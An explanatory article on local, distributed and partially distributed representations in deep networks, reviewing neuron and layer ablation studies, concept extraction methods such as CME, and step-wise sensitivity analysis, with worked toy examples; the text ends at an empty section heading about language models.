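# Partially distributed representations and the unequal importance of neurons and layers in deep networks

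## What are local, distributed and partially distributed representations?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the numbers used in that arithmetic. During training, the inner parts of the network also come to stand for concepts that nobody assigned to them, such as edges, floppy ears or parts of speech. The pattern of inner values that stands for a concept is called a representation. It is local if one part carries the concept alone, distributed if all the parts of a layer carry it jointly, and partially distributed if several parts carry it, but far fewer than all.

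The difference matters to anyone who wants to explain a network's behaviour by looking inside it. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) ask whether a subset of a layer's neurons or the whole layer is the right level of analysis, and leave the question open. They add that the field has no generally accepted way to identify which neurons matter most for a given analysis.

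### A small network

Suppose a network receives a picture with a left and a right half, and outputs 1 if exactly one half is bright and 0 otherwise. Each neuron in the network is a unit that computes a single number for the picture, called its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs. This network's first layer has two neurons, P and Q. P has activation 1 if the left half is bright and 0 if it is dark, and Q does the same for the right half.

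The second layer also has two neurons, A and B, which take their inputs from P and Q. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write the general rule as

$$t_j^{(i)} = \sigma\Big(b_j^{(i)} + \sum_p w_{p,j}^{(i-1)}\, t_p^{(i-1)}\Big)$$

where $t_j^{(i)}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $i$. Each weight $w$ fixes how strongly one neuron of the layer below affects this one, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. A common choice for $\sigma$, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Give A the weights 1 from P and −1 from Q, give B the reverse, and set both biases to zero. Then A = max(0, P − Q) and B = max(0, Q − P), and the output is A + B. With only the left half bright, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. With both halves bright, A and B are both 0, and so is the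 output.

Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block (one layer or a few consecutive ones) to its output, so that information can bypass the block. In the small network, a residual connection around the second layer would make it pass on P + A and Q + B instead of A and B. Deleting the layer's own contribution, A and B, would then still let P and Q through.

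The word "neuron" can mean different things in image networks, because they run the same detector at every position of the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes a layer's output as a cube in which two axes give the position and the third gives the channel, or detector. The article counts every cell of the cube as a neuron, which gives tens of thousands of neurons but only hundreds of channels. Studies that remove parts of image networks usually treat the whole channel as the neuron. For language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word only for values that come immediately after a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, but it is also commonly used for one coordinate of any layer's output.

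### From one neuron to all of them

The standard definitions come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. They considered this compatible with a division of labour between brain regions. Representations can be "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with different modules handling different kinds of thing and distributed patterns inside each module.

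Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Well-known experiments found a neuron that seemed close to this, responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. More generally, Földiák (2002) points out in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that a cell which responds to very few of the stimuli tested may still respond to others that nobody has tried. The same caution applies to neurons in artificial networks, though there experimenters can at least record every neuron and test far more inputs.

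Partially distributed representations have no fixed numerical boundaries. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls a representation across two to five neurons fairly sparse, one across 10 to 20% of a layer fairly dense, and anything beyond that completely dense. Földiák thinks the brain uses a compromise, in which a relatively small subset of neurons represents each item.

### What ten neurons can encode

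A layer of ten neurons, each either on or off, can encode ten items if each item has its own neuron. If each item is encoded by exactly three active neurons, the layer can encode (10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 items, one for each possible pattern. If any pattern is allowed, including the one with every neuron off, it can encode 2¹⁰ = 1,024 items.

| Code | Items | Items that use a given neuron as "on" | Effect of losing that neuron |
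|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron on | 10 | 1 | One item disappears, nine are untouched |
| Exactly three on | 120 | 36 | 36 items leave an incomplete pattern, 84 are untouched |
| Any pattern | 1,024 | 512 | 512 items turn into other valid items |

A dense code is robust only as long as it leaves most of its capacity unused, which is why the last column may seem to conflict with the usual claim that distributed codes are robust. Földiák's own comparison gives local codes no fault tolerance and dense codes a very high degree of it. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) traces that tolerance to the dense code's high redundancy, and a layer that uses all 1,024 patterns has no redundancy left. The middle code can also give up capacity for robustness. From its 120 patterns, one can pick 13 such that no two share more than one neuron. If an active neuron then fails, the remaining two still identify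 the item, so the layer holds three more items than the local code and survives a loss that the local code does not.

A local code can also gain robustness by duplicating neurons. Földiák and Endres allow a local code to use a small set of neurons for each item, as long as no neuron serves two items. Using two neurons per item would cut the capacity of the ten-neuron layer to five items, but it can make the code much more reliable. In Földiák's example, duplicating units that work 99% of the time raises reliability to 99.99%, provided they fail independently.

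There is a second source of capacity, which has to do with how broadly each neuron responds. Hinton and colleagues considered neurons that each respond to a zone in a space of possible features, such as the position and orientation of an edge. Wide, overlapping zones look like a recipe for imprecision. Yet the accuracy $a$ with which the active neurons jointly locate a feature grows as

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

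for $n$ zones of radius $r$ in a $k$-dimensional space, because wider zones have more boundaries for a moving feature to cross. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. This breaks down when many features are present at once, since each zone then contains several and the pattern no longer tells them apart.

Distributed codes also help networks generalise between similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same neurons, the weight changes also make the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. If each ape has its own neuron, learning about chimpanzees doesn't affect predictions about gorillas unless the designer adds another mechanism.

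A local code is easier to read than a partially distributed one, at least in principle. Someone who knows the code can identify an item from one neuron if the code is local, but has to find the right three if it uses three neurons per item. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million sets of three. Readability also depends on which concept one is looking for. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. With four colours and four shapes, a code with one neuron per combination needs sixteen neurons, while a code with one neuron per colour and one per shape needs eight. In the eight-neuron code, a green square activates two neurons, so the object is partially distributed, while "green" on its own is local. Four neurons are enough if any pattern may stand for any combination, but then a weighted sum of activations generally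 cannot pick out a colour or a shape.

A trained network comes with no list of what each neuron represents, and a single neuron may respond to a mixture of things that has no name. This may be why participants in the human tests in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) found features from distributed representations significantly easier to interpret than features from local ones, most of all in the deepest layers. Features from distributed representations can be directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. Overlapping directions let a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is known as superposition.

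### Ablation and importance

A neuron may represent something without the network needing that neuron. The usual test of need is ablation, which means removing a part of a trained network, or fixing its value, and measuring what changes. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons singly and in groups, an approach it describes as inspired by decades of neuroscience on the effects of damage. The importance of a part is how much a stated measure of performance changes when someone alters that part in a stated way.

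A neuron's measured importance depends on how performance is measured and how the neuron is altered. Losing the only neuron for cats might ruin a classifier's performance on cats but, if one test picture in a thousand shows a cat, lower its overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Amjad and colleagues mostly set neurons to zero, but in a few cases they found the network slightly more robust when they used each neuron's average activation instead. The choice can make a large difference. A neuron with activation 5 on every input carries no information, and fixing it at its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero may disrupt every later layer that relies on that constant 5.

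Two small cases, both close to ones Amjad and colleagues discuss, show how much the results of reasonable tests can differ. Suppose neurons C and D are copies: both have activation 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 when it does not. The network reports a cat whenever C + D exceeds one half, and half of the test pictures contain cats. Fixing C at zero lowers the sum on a cat picture from 2 to 1, which is still above one half, so accuracy stays at 100%. The same is true of D. If both are fixed at zero, the network never reports a cat, and accuracy falls to 50%.

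Whether removing one copy is harmless depends on the layer above. If the network required a sum above 1.5, losing either copy would be as bad as losing both, unless someone doubled the remaining copy's outgoing weight. Amjad and colleagues call two identical neurons redundant because either can replace the other once the outgoing weights are adjusted, but they do not claim that the network would work without the adjustment.

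The network with the two-part picture shows the other case if all four combinations of bright and dark are equally common. The right answer is the exclusive-or of P and Q, which is yes if exactly one of them is on and no otherwise. P alone gives no information about this answer, because the answer is yes for half of the pictures with a bright left half and half of those with a dark one. But fixing P at zero makes the output equal to Q, which is correct for every picture with a dark left half and wrong for every picture with a bright one. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and fixing Q instead has the same effect.

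| | Information one neuron gives about the answer | Accuracy, one neuron fixed at zero | Accuracy, both fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied neurons | 1 bit (all of it) | 100% | 50% |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

Ranking neurons by the information each one carries puts the copies at the top and the exclusive-or pair at the bottom, while ablating neurons one at a time gives the reverse order. Only ablating both neurons of a pair together ranks the two pairs equally. This is a good reason to test sets of neurons, although the number of sets grows very quickly with the number of neurons. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) handles this by computing how probable each mask (a choice of neurons to switch off) is, given that the network still performs the task correctly. This captures interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss.

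### Unequal, spread out or redundant

Three claims about networks are easy to confuse. The first is that some parts matter more than others. The second is that a concept is spread over several parts, so no single part is enough to read it. The third is that parts are redundant, with the same information available from more than one of them. None of these claims implies either of the others, and one small example for each is enough to prove this.

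Unequal importance, distribution and redundancy can each occur without the other two. Suppose each of ten neurons detects one kind of animal, and half of the pictures in the test set are dogs while the other nine kinds share the rest equally. Losing the dog neuron lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points and losing any other lowers it by between 5 and 6, yet each concept is represented by one neuron and no neuron can replace another. In the exclusive-or network, the answer is distributed over P and Q, but the two are equally important and neither can replace the other. The copied cat neurons are redundant, but they are equally important and the concept can be read from either one.

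The same is true of layers. Even if a few layers matter far more than the rest, a given concept may be carried by few or many of the neurons within them. And if a network still performs well after a layer is removed, that layer may have been doing nothing useful, or another may have been able to supply the same information. Removing both layers together is one way to find out which.

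## What is the argument for explaining groups of neurons in key layers?

Anyone who wants to explain a network has to decide which parts to describe. Describing every neuron separately takes a long time, and a description of a whole layer may be too coarse to be useful. One proposal is to describe groups of neurons, and only in the layers that matter most. The following four steps are a reconstruction of the case for it:

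1. The neurons in a layer differ in importance.
2. The layers of a network differ in importance.
3. In the layers that matter, several neurons carry a given concept, but far fewer than all.
4. Explanations should therefore name groups of neurons in those layers.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about networks, and step 4 is advice. Different experiments bear on each of them.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
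|---|---|---|
| 1. Neurons differ | Ablating neurons singly and in sets | Similar losses whichever neurons go |
| 2. Layers differ | Removing a layer, or resetting it to its initial weights | Similar losses whichever layer changes |
| 3. Several neurons carry a concept | Reading the concept from larger and larger sets of neurons, then ablating those sets | One neuron is enough, or accuracy keeps rising until the set includes the whole layer |
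| 4. Explanations should name groups | Repeating the search on new data, and asking people what the groups respond to | Different groups each time, groups nobody can describe, or another unit that works better |

Pruning and lottery tickets provide evidence about steps 1 and 2, because one can count how many of the surviving weights belong to each neuron and layer. Similarity between layers is weaker evidence about importance, since a layer that changes its input only slightly may still make a change the network needs.

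### Why step 4 needs more than steps 1 to 3

Steps 1 to 3 could all be true of a network that groups of neurons explain poorly. Suppose six neurons in an important layer each carry the same information about dogs, and the network needs any three of them. A search for the smallest sufficient group could return any of the 20 possible groups of three, and a second search with different pictures might return the three neurons that the first search left out. Both groups would pass the same test, but neither would adequately describe how the network recognises dogs. A useful group has to be stable, meaning that similar searches find roughly the same neurons.

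The explanation also has to be intelligible. Three neurons might jointly predict "dog" very well while each responds to a mixture of dog heads, car doors and printed text. If the explanation only identified those neurons, an engineer would know where to intervene, but nobody would know what the network had detected in the picture.

*Local vs distributed representations* supports explaining combinations of neurons rather than single ones. It found that features from sparse distributed representations were easier for people to interpret than single neurons and contributed more to the network's decisions. But such a feature can be a direction that gives some weight to every neuron in the layer, so the result doesn't show that the combinations are small.

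There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. If an early layer detects edges, resetting it would ruin the recognition of every animal, so the layer is very important, but we would not expect to find "dog" in a few of its neurons. A layer is key only relative to the behaviour being studied, and a researcher who ranks layers by their effect on overall accuracy may search the wrong one.

### Step-wise sensitivity analysis

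The phrase "partially distributed representations" appears in the title of a 2019 paper by Botty Dimanov and Mateja Jamnik of the University of Cambridge, *Step-wise Sensitivity Analysis: Identifying Partially Distributed Representations for Interpretable Deep Learning*. Jamnik's *Publications* lists it as an eleven-page paper at a workshop on debugging machine-learning models.

Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how much a network's output would change if one of its inputs, such as a pixel, changed slightly. It computes the slope of the output with respect to every pixel by working backwards through the layers. If the network were linear, these slopes would be the same for every picture and would describe the network completely. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) points out that the slopes give only a local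 linear approximation of a deep network.

Dimanov and Jamnik apply the idea one layer at a time. They approximate a neuron's activation $a$ as a linear function of the activations $h_p$ in the layer before it. In standard notation, around the activations $h^*$ that a particular picture produces, this is

$$a(h) \approx a(h^*) + \sum_p s_p\,(h_p - h_p^*), \qquad s_p = \frac{\partial a}{\partial h_p}\Big|_{h = h^*}$$

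Each slope $s_p$ acts as the weight of neuron $p$ in the approximation. The method keeps the neurons whose weights are outliers and treats them as the distributed code for the neuron above. It aggregates the results over many inputs so that they describe the network rather than its response to a single picture. Finally, it links the retained neurons across layers into a dependency graph.

In a made-up example, a ReLU neuron that responds to dog heads receives input from five neurons, with weights of 3.0 from "floppy ears", 0.2 from "fur", 0.1 from "grass", −0.1 from "sky" and −2.0 from "wheels". One common rule for finding outliers uses the quartiles, which for five numbers can be the second and fourth smallest. Here they are −0.1 and 0.2, a gap of 0.3. The rule counts a weight as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this gap beyond either quartile, so below −0.55 or above 0.65. Only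 the weights from "floppy ears" and "wheels" are outliers, so the graph would link the dog-head neuron to those two neurons. The next step would approximate each of them in terms of the layer below.

A group found this way can include evidence against a concept as well as for it. For example, wheels make the dog-head neuron less active. The number of neurons the rule keeps also depends on the weights. If all five weights had been between 0.9 and 1.1, the rule might have kept none of the neurons, even though the dog-head neuron would depend on all five about equally. An outlier rule is designed to find a few neurons that stand out, so finding them is weak evidence that the rest don't matter.

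Dimanov and Jamnik compared the dependency graphs of ten classes and reported that classes share parts of their graphs, and that these shared parts fall into semantically related groups. For example, if dogs and wolves depend on the same neurons while trucks depend on others, the neurons that dogs and wolves share may well correspond to something general, such as fur or muzzles. This is relevant to whether groups of neurons are intelligible, but it doesn't settle whether they are stable. Testing stability would require comparing graphs from separately chosen pictures or from several trainings of the same network.

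### What outlier weights can miss

A linear approximation describes a neuron's behaviour near one point, which can be misleading, as the copied cat neurons C and D show. On a cat picture, their sum is far above the threshold, so a small change to either neuron doesn't change the answer. Both slopes are therefore zero, even though switching both neurons off reverses the answer.

Aggregating over inputs helps only if the slopes vary between inputs. A ReLU neuron's slopes equal its incoming weights while it is on and are all zero while it is off. If the dog-head neuron is on for 40% of the pictures, the average slopes are 1.2, 0.08, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.8, and the outliers are still ears and wheels. Averaging helps more when a step also includes an operation such as max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, because which neurons' activations are passed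 on then varies between pictures.

The other weakness is that finding an outlier weight does not measure its effect. Suppose a dog picture produces the activations in the table below, and the dog-head neuron has no bias. The neuron's activation is then 3.0 + 4.0 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0 = 6.9.

| Neuron below | Weight | Outlier? | Activation | Dog-head activation if this neuron is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
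| Floppy ears | 3.0 | Yes | 1 | 3.9 |
| Fur | 0.2 | No | 20 | 2.9 |
| Grass | 0.1 | No | 2 | 6.7 |
| Sky | −0.1 | No | 3 | 7.2 |
| Wheels | −2.0 | Yes | 0 | 6.9 |

The outlier rule discards fur, whose removal has the largest effect, and keeps wheels, whose removal has no effect on this picture. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's activation would rank fur first. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog similarly multiplies each pixel's slope by its value to explain a network's score for "fireboat". But multiplying weights by activations only predicts the effect on one neuron in the next layer. Removing a neuron may not change the network's final answer if other neurons supply the same information.

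*Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) makes the general objection that sensitivity analysis gives the slope of the output, not an explanation of the classification. In a hidden layer, the slopes are even harder to interpret because they refer to neurons whose meaning is unknown. A graph of these neurons shows which ones are linked, but someone still has to find out what each one responds to.

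Other ways of drawing the graph avoid some of these problems. Horta and Mileo link neurons by statistical correlations between their activations, and use the graph to find the most important neurons for each class. Correlations don't depend on a linear approximation around one picture, but they don't measure effects. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, 2024) builds a graph from interventions, which test whether the prediction would have been higher if signals could not flow along certain paths, or if some components of a layer were weaker or absent. In one example, a network mistook a white wolf for a malamute, a breed of sled dog, and the graph traced the mistake to features for the head and body of the wrong class. Interventions give more direct evidence than correlations that a network relies on a group of neurons.

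### Class representations from 5% of the parameters

Dimanov continued this work in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (December 2020), which criticises explanations that only rank input features by importance. Dimanov designed an attack that modifies a trained network's parameters, and used it to show that a feature's apparent importance is not reliable evidence of whether the network is fair. For example, a regulator who found that a lending model gave little importance to applicants' sex could not conclude that it treated men and women equally.

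Dimanov proposes two frameworks, DGINN and CME, as one solution. They break a network's function into more meaningful parts. Together they can reportedly extract representations of specific classes from 5% of the network's parameters, and representations of concepts with an average F1 score of 86%. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the predictor finds. The 5% figure probably comes from DGINN, since the main paper on CME reports an F1 score of about 86% but doesn't give a share of parameters.

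The 5% figure supports step 3 less strongly than it may seem to, because it is a share of parameters, not neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with 1,000 incoming weights. Five per cent of the million weights is 50,000, which could be all the incoming weights of 50 neurons or 50 weights for each of the 1,000 neurons. Only the first case would fit the idea of a small group. The figure also does not imply that a few layers matter most, because every layer might contribute 5% of its own parameters. Finally, extracting a class representation from some parameters does not show that the network could still recognise the class without the others.

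*Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, 2021) describes research that looked for the smallest set of paths through VGG-16, an image classifier, that would preserve its prediction. It reached about 87% sparsity, so roughly 13% of the parts under selection remained, and the paths differed between classes. Because this tests whether the remaining parts are sufficient for the prediction, it is a stronger result than the 5% figure on its own, even though 13% is a larger share.

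### Reading concepts from chosen layers

Concept-based model extraction (CME) starts from concepts that people have already named. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) ask in *Now You See Me (CME)* whether a network $f$ behaves as if it worked in two stages, $f(x) = q(p(x))$, where $p$ turns a picture into a list of concepts and $q$ turns the concepts into an answer. For birds, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and the answer would be the species.

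To approximate $p$, they take a small set of pictures with concept labels, record each layer's activations, and train a separate predictor for every combination of layer and concept. A network with five layers and six concepts needs thirty predictors. For each concept $i$ they then choose the layer whose predictor makes the fewest errors:

$$l^i = \arg\min_{l}\, \ell(g_i^l, i)$$

where $g_i^l$ is the predictor that reads concept $i$ from layer $l$, and $\ell$ is its error rate. Different concepts can come from different layers, which avoids having to find one layer that suits both simple and complex concepts. To approximate $q$, they train a decision tree or a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to predict the network's answers from the concepts. The fidelity of the result is how often its answers match those of the network.

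They tested CME on two networks that classify simple white shapes, one by shape and the other by both shape and size, and on a network that classifies 200 species of bird. The shape experiments used 100 pictures with concept labels, and the bird experiment used fifteen per species. Net2Vec, one of the methods they compared, reads concepts from a single convolutional layer after averaging over positions in the picture. A concept bottleneck model is a network retrained so that each neuron in one layer stands for one named concept, so that layer's code is local by design.

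| Network | Its own accuracy | Fidelity of CME | Fidelity of Net2Vec | Fidelity of the bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100.0% | 24.5% | not tested |
| Shape and size | 100% | 99.3% | 38.3% | not tested |
| Bird species | 82.7% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

The scores for shapes are less impressive than they look, because the network was trained to output those same shapes. Predicting "heart" from one of the last layers of a network trained to output "heart" explains little about how the network reached its answer. Net2Vec's 24.5% is also odd. The dataset contains equal numbers of squares, ellipses and hearts, so always answering "square" should score about 33%. CME predicted shape and size accurately when the task needed them but did poorly on concepts the task didn't need, such as position. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the networks kept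 mainly the information they used.

CME was barely better than Net2Vec on the birds, which are a harder test. An F1 score of 86% per concept still allows many mistakes with 112 concepts, and a quarter of the test pictures had at least four concepts wrong. Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relies partly on information outside the named concepts, since even the bottleneck model, which they treat as an upper bound, was only 75.7% accurate. That is plausible, but one trained bottleneck model doesn't prove an upper bound, and some of the gap may come from predictors that fail to read concepts the network does represent. The concepts themselves are informative enough, because a logistic regression given the true values of just 32 of them could identify the species with over 96% accuracy.

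CME gives some support to the idea of choosing layers, but it selects the layer where a concept is easiest to read. Step 2 concerns layers that performance depends on, and CME's selection rule doesn't involve altering a layer to measure the effect on performance. CME also doesn't show how many neurons carry a concept, because each predictor receives the activations of the whole layer. Training the predictors on progressively smaller sets of neurons would show how few are enough to read the concept, and ablating those neurons would show whether the network needs them.

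## Are some neurons more important than others?

Experimenters can test step 1 of the argument directly by deleting neurons from a trained network and counting the new mistakes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues did this with three image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). The smallest has two layers between input and output and classifies handwritten digits (MNIST). The second has eleven layers and sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). The third has fifty layers with residual connections and sorts photographs into the thousand classes of ImageNet.

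They deleted a neuron by fixing its activation at zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing the activation at its average did more harm, though Amjad and colleagues saw the opposite in a few cases. Deleting one neuron at a time measures how much each matters on its own. Cumulative ablation deletes more and more neurons, here in random order, and tracks accuracy as it falls towards chance.

### Networks that memorise break sooner

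For the cumulative tests, Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on data with a share of the labels shuffled, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. As deletions accumulated, these networks lost accuracy on their training pictures much sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures (1 would mean identical rankings).

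Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so deleting a neuron at random is more likely to remove something the network needs. The importance of a typical neuron therefore depends on how the network was trained, even among networks with the same design.

Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of neurons at each step, complicates this. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels withstood the deletion of neurons up to roughly the share switched off in training, then lost accuracy quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network could copy its information into just enough neurons to withstand dropout. Its neurons would then be redundant, like the copied cat neurons.

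### Selective neurons and important neurons

Random deletions can't show which neurons matter most. To find out, Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons singly and compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity, which they defined as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A neuron that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0.

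A neuron's selectivity predicted its importance poorly. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, but nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Replacing selectivity with the amount of information a neuron carries about the class gave similar results.

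Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, summarised the finding for a general audience as "cat neurons" being no more important than confusing ones. This goes slightly further than the experiment, which measured selectivity for classes, because a neuron can be easy to interpret without being selective for a class. For example, if four of ten classes are furry animals, a neuron that detects fur perfectly might have an average activation of 3 for each of those four and 0 for the other six. Its highest class average is 3 and its average over the remaining nine classes is 1, so its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds faintly to a few cat pictures and to nothing else has a selectivity of 1.

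The result doesn't count against step 1 either. Morcos and colleagues say that some neurons may matter more than others, and that it may be possible to predict which. They point to the total size of a neuron's incoming weights, which earlier work on pruning had found to be a good predictor. In their networks, this total was unrelated or negatively related to selectivity.

Some evidence also suggests that deleting neurons one at a time understates the value of selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, report that Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they deleted single neurons, but that selectivity appeared beneficial when they deleted neurons cumulatively. Redundancy among the selective neurons could explain the difference.

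### One class or all of them

Much of the disagreement disappears when one measures accuracy on each class separately. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted single neurons from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. One neuron in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, responds to beds. Deleting it lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

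All 365 classes have the same number of test pictures, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. An overall loss of 0.2 points equals a loss of about 73 points on a single class, and youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of that loss.

The bed neuron was not unusual. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of the same network, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but deleting any single neuron in the layers tested lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Deleting more selective neurons lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

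With only 200 test pictures per class, the largest of 365 losses will look big by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a control. They deleted random directions in the layer's activation space instead of single neurons, and the largest loss was smaller. Chance would inflate the largest loss in both cases, so the difference suggests that individual neurons specialise.

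Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested larger groups of neurons in VGG-16, a deeper network also trained on the 365 scenes. They labelled each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by comparing where in a picture the neuron was most active with where a separate program found objects, parts, materials and colours. They then deleted each neuron in turn to see how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others.

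For ski resorts, the four most important neurons detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting these four lowered accuracy on "ski resort or not" from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table gives the results for larger deletions.

| Deleted from the layer of 512 | "Ski resort or not" (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important neurons for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
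| The other 492 neurons | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Within this layer, the 20 neurons are very nearly necessary and sufficient for recognising ski resorts, but they have almost no effect on overall accuracy. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training pictures and measured the damage on others, so they did not pick neurons whose deletion just happened to lower accuracy on the test set. The results were similar across all 365 scenes. Deleting the top 20 neurons for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that scene, while deleting the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

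This is some of the best evidence for a partially distributed representation in an image network, since 20 neurons are only 4% of the layer. But the experimenters chose the number 20, and the neurons in the group are far from equal, with the first four accounting for 17 of the 28 points lost. The groups for different scenes must also overlap heavily. Giving each of 365 scenes its own 20 neurons would take 7,300 neurons, and the layer has 512, so on average each neuron is in the top 20 for about fourteen scenes. This fits another of the experimenters' results, that the neurons that matter to many scenes are the ones that best match a nameable concept. For example, a neuron that detects snow helps to identify ski resorts, and presumably also glaciers and igloos.

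Bau and colleagues ran a related experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches. This time they chose neurons by what each one represents, without first measuring its effect. Deleting the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from the generated pictures and left the buildings intact. The network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also contribute to trees.

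### Could a network do without selective neurons?

Deleting a neuron shows how much a network depends on it after training has built everything else around it. It can't show whether the network had to develop neurons of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos investigated this by changing the training itself. Training normally adjusts the weights to minimise a measure of error called the loss, and they added a term to it:

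$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the neurons in the convolutional layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective neurons and a negative one penalises them.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was still as accurate as the original. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tried, and the largest rewards brought accuracy on Tiny ImageNet down to about 25%.

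Penalizing class selectivity in single neurons could just move that selectivity into combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest class selectivity. They found that the penalty lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In those layers, class information may have moved from single neurons into combinations of them.

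These results are compatible with those of Bau and colleagues, because one network may depend heavily on its snow detector while a differently trained network recognises ski resorts without one. An explanation based on selective neurons therefore describes the solution that one network found, and may not apply to others. The experiments also penalised selectivity for classes, so they would have penalised the fur detector from the earlier example less than a neuron selective for a single animal.

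### Three measures that disagree

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared several measures on the same neurons. They trained one network design, with three convolutional layers and two further layers of 512 neurons, separately on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. Deletions lowered accuracy much more on some classes than on others. In the network trained on Japanese characters, deletions in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and by only 0.4 on another.

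Meyes and colleagues drew a map of individual neurons, placing those with similar activations close together. They coloured it by how active each neuron was for an example picture, then by its class selectivity, and then by how deleting it affected accuracy on each class. The coloured clusters differed between the three versions. For instance, the neurons most selective for trousers were not always the ones most active for a picture of trousers. They conclude that none of the three measures alone is enough to indicate a neuron's importance.

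The evidence for this is weaker than for the other findings, because they compared the maps by eye and did not calculate how strongly the measures agreed. They also use "importance" to mean a neuron's whole role in the task. If it meant only the change in accuracy after a deletion, the third measure would indicate it by definition. Their more useful point is that deleting a neuron doesn't reveal whether it matters by itself or only as part of an important path.

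### A handful of neurons that disable a language model

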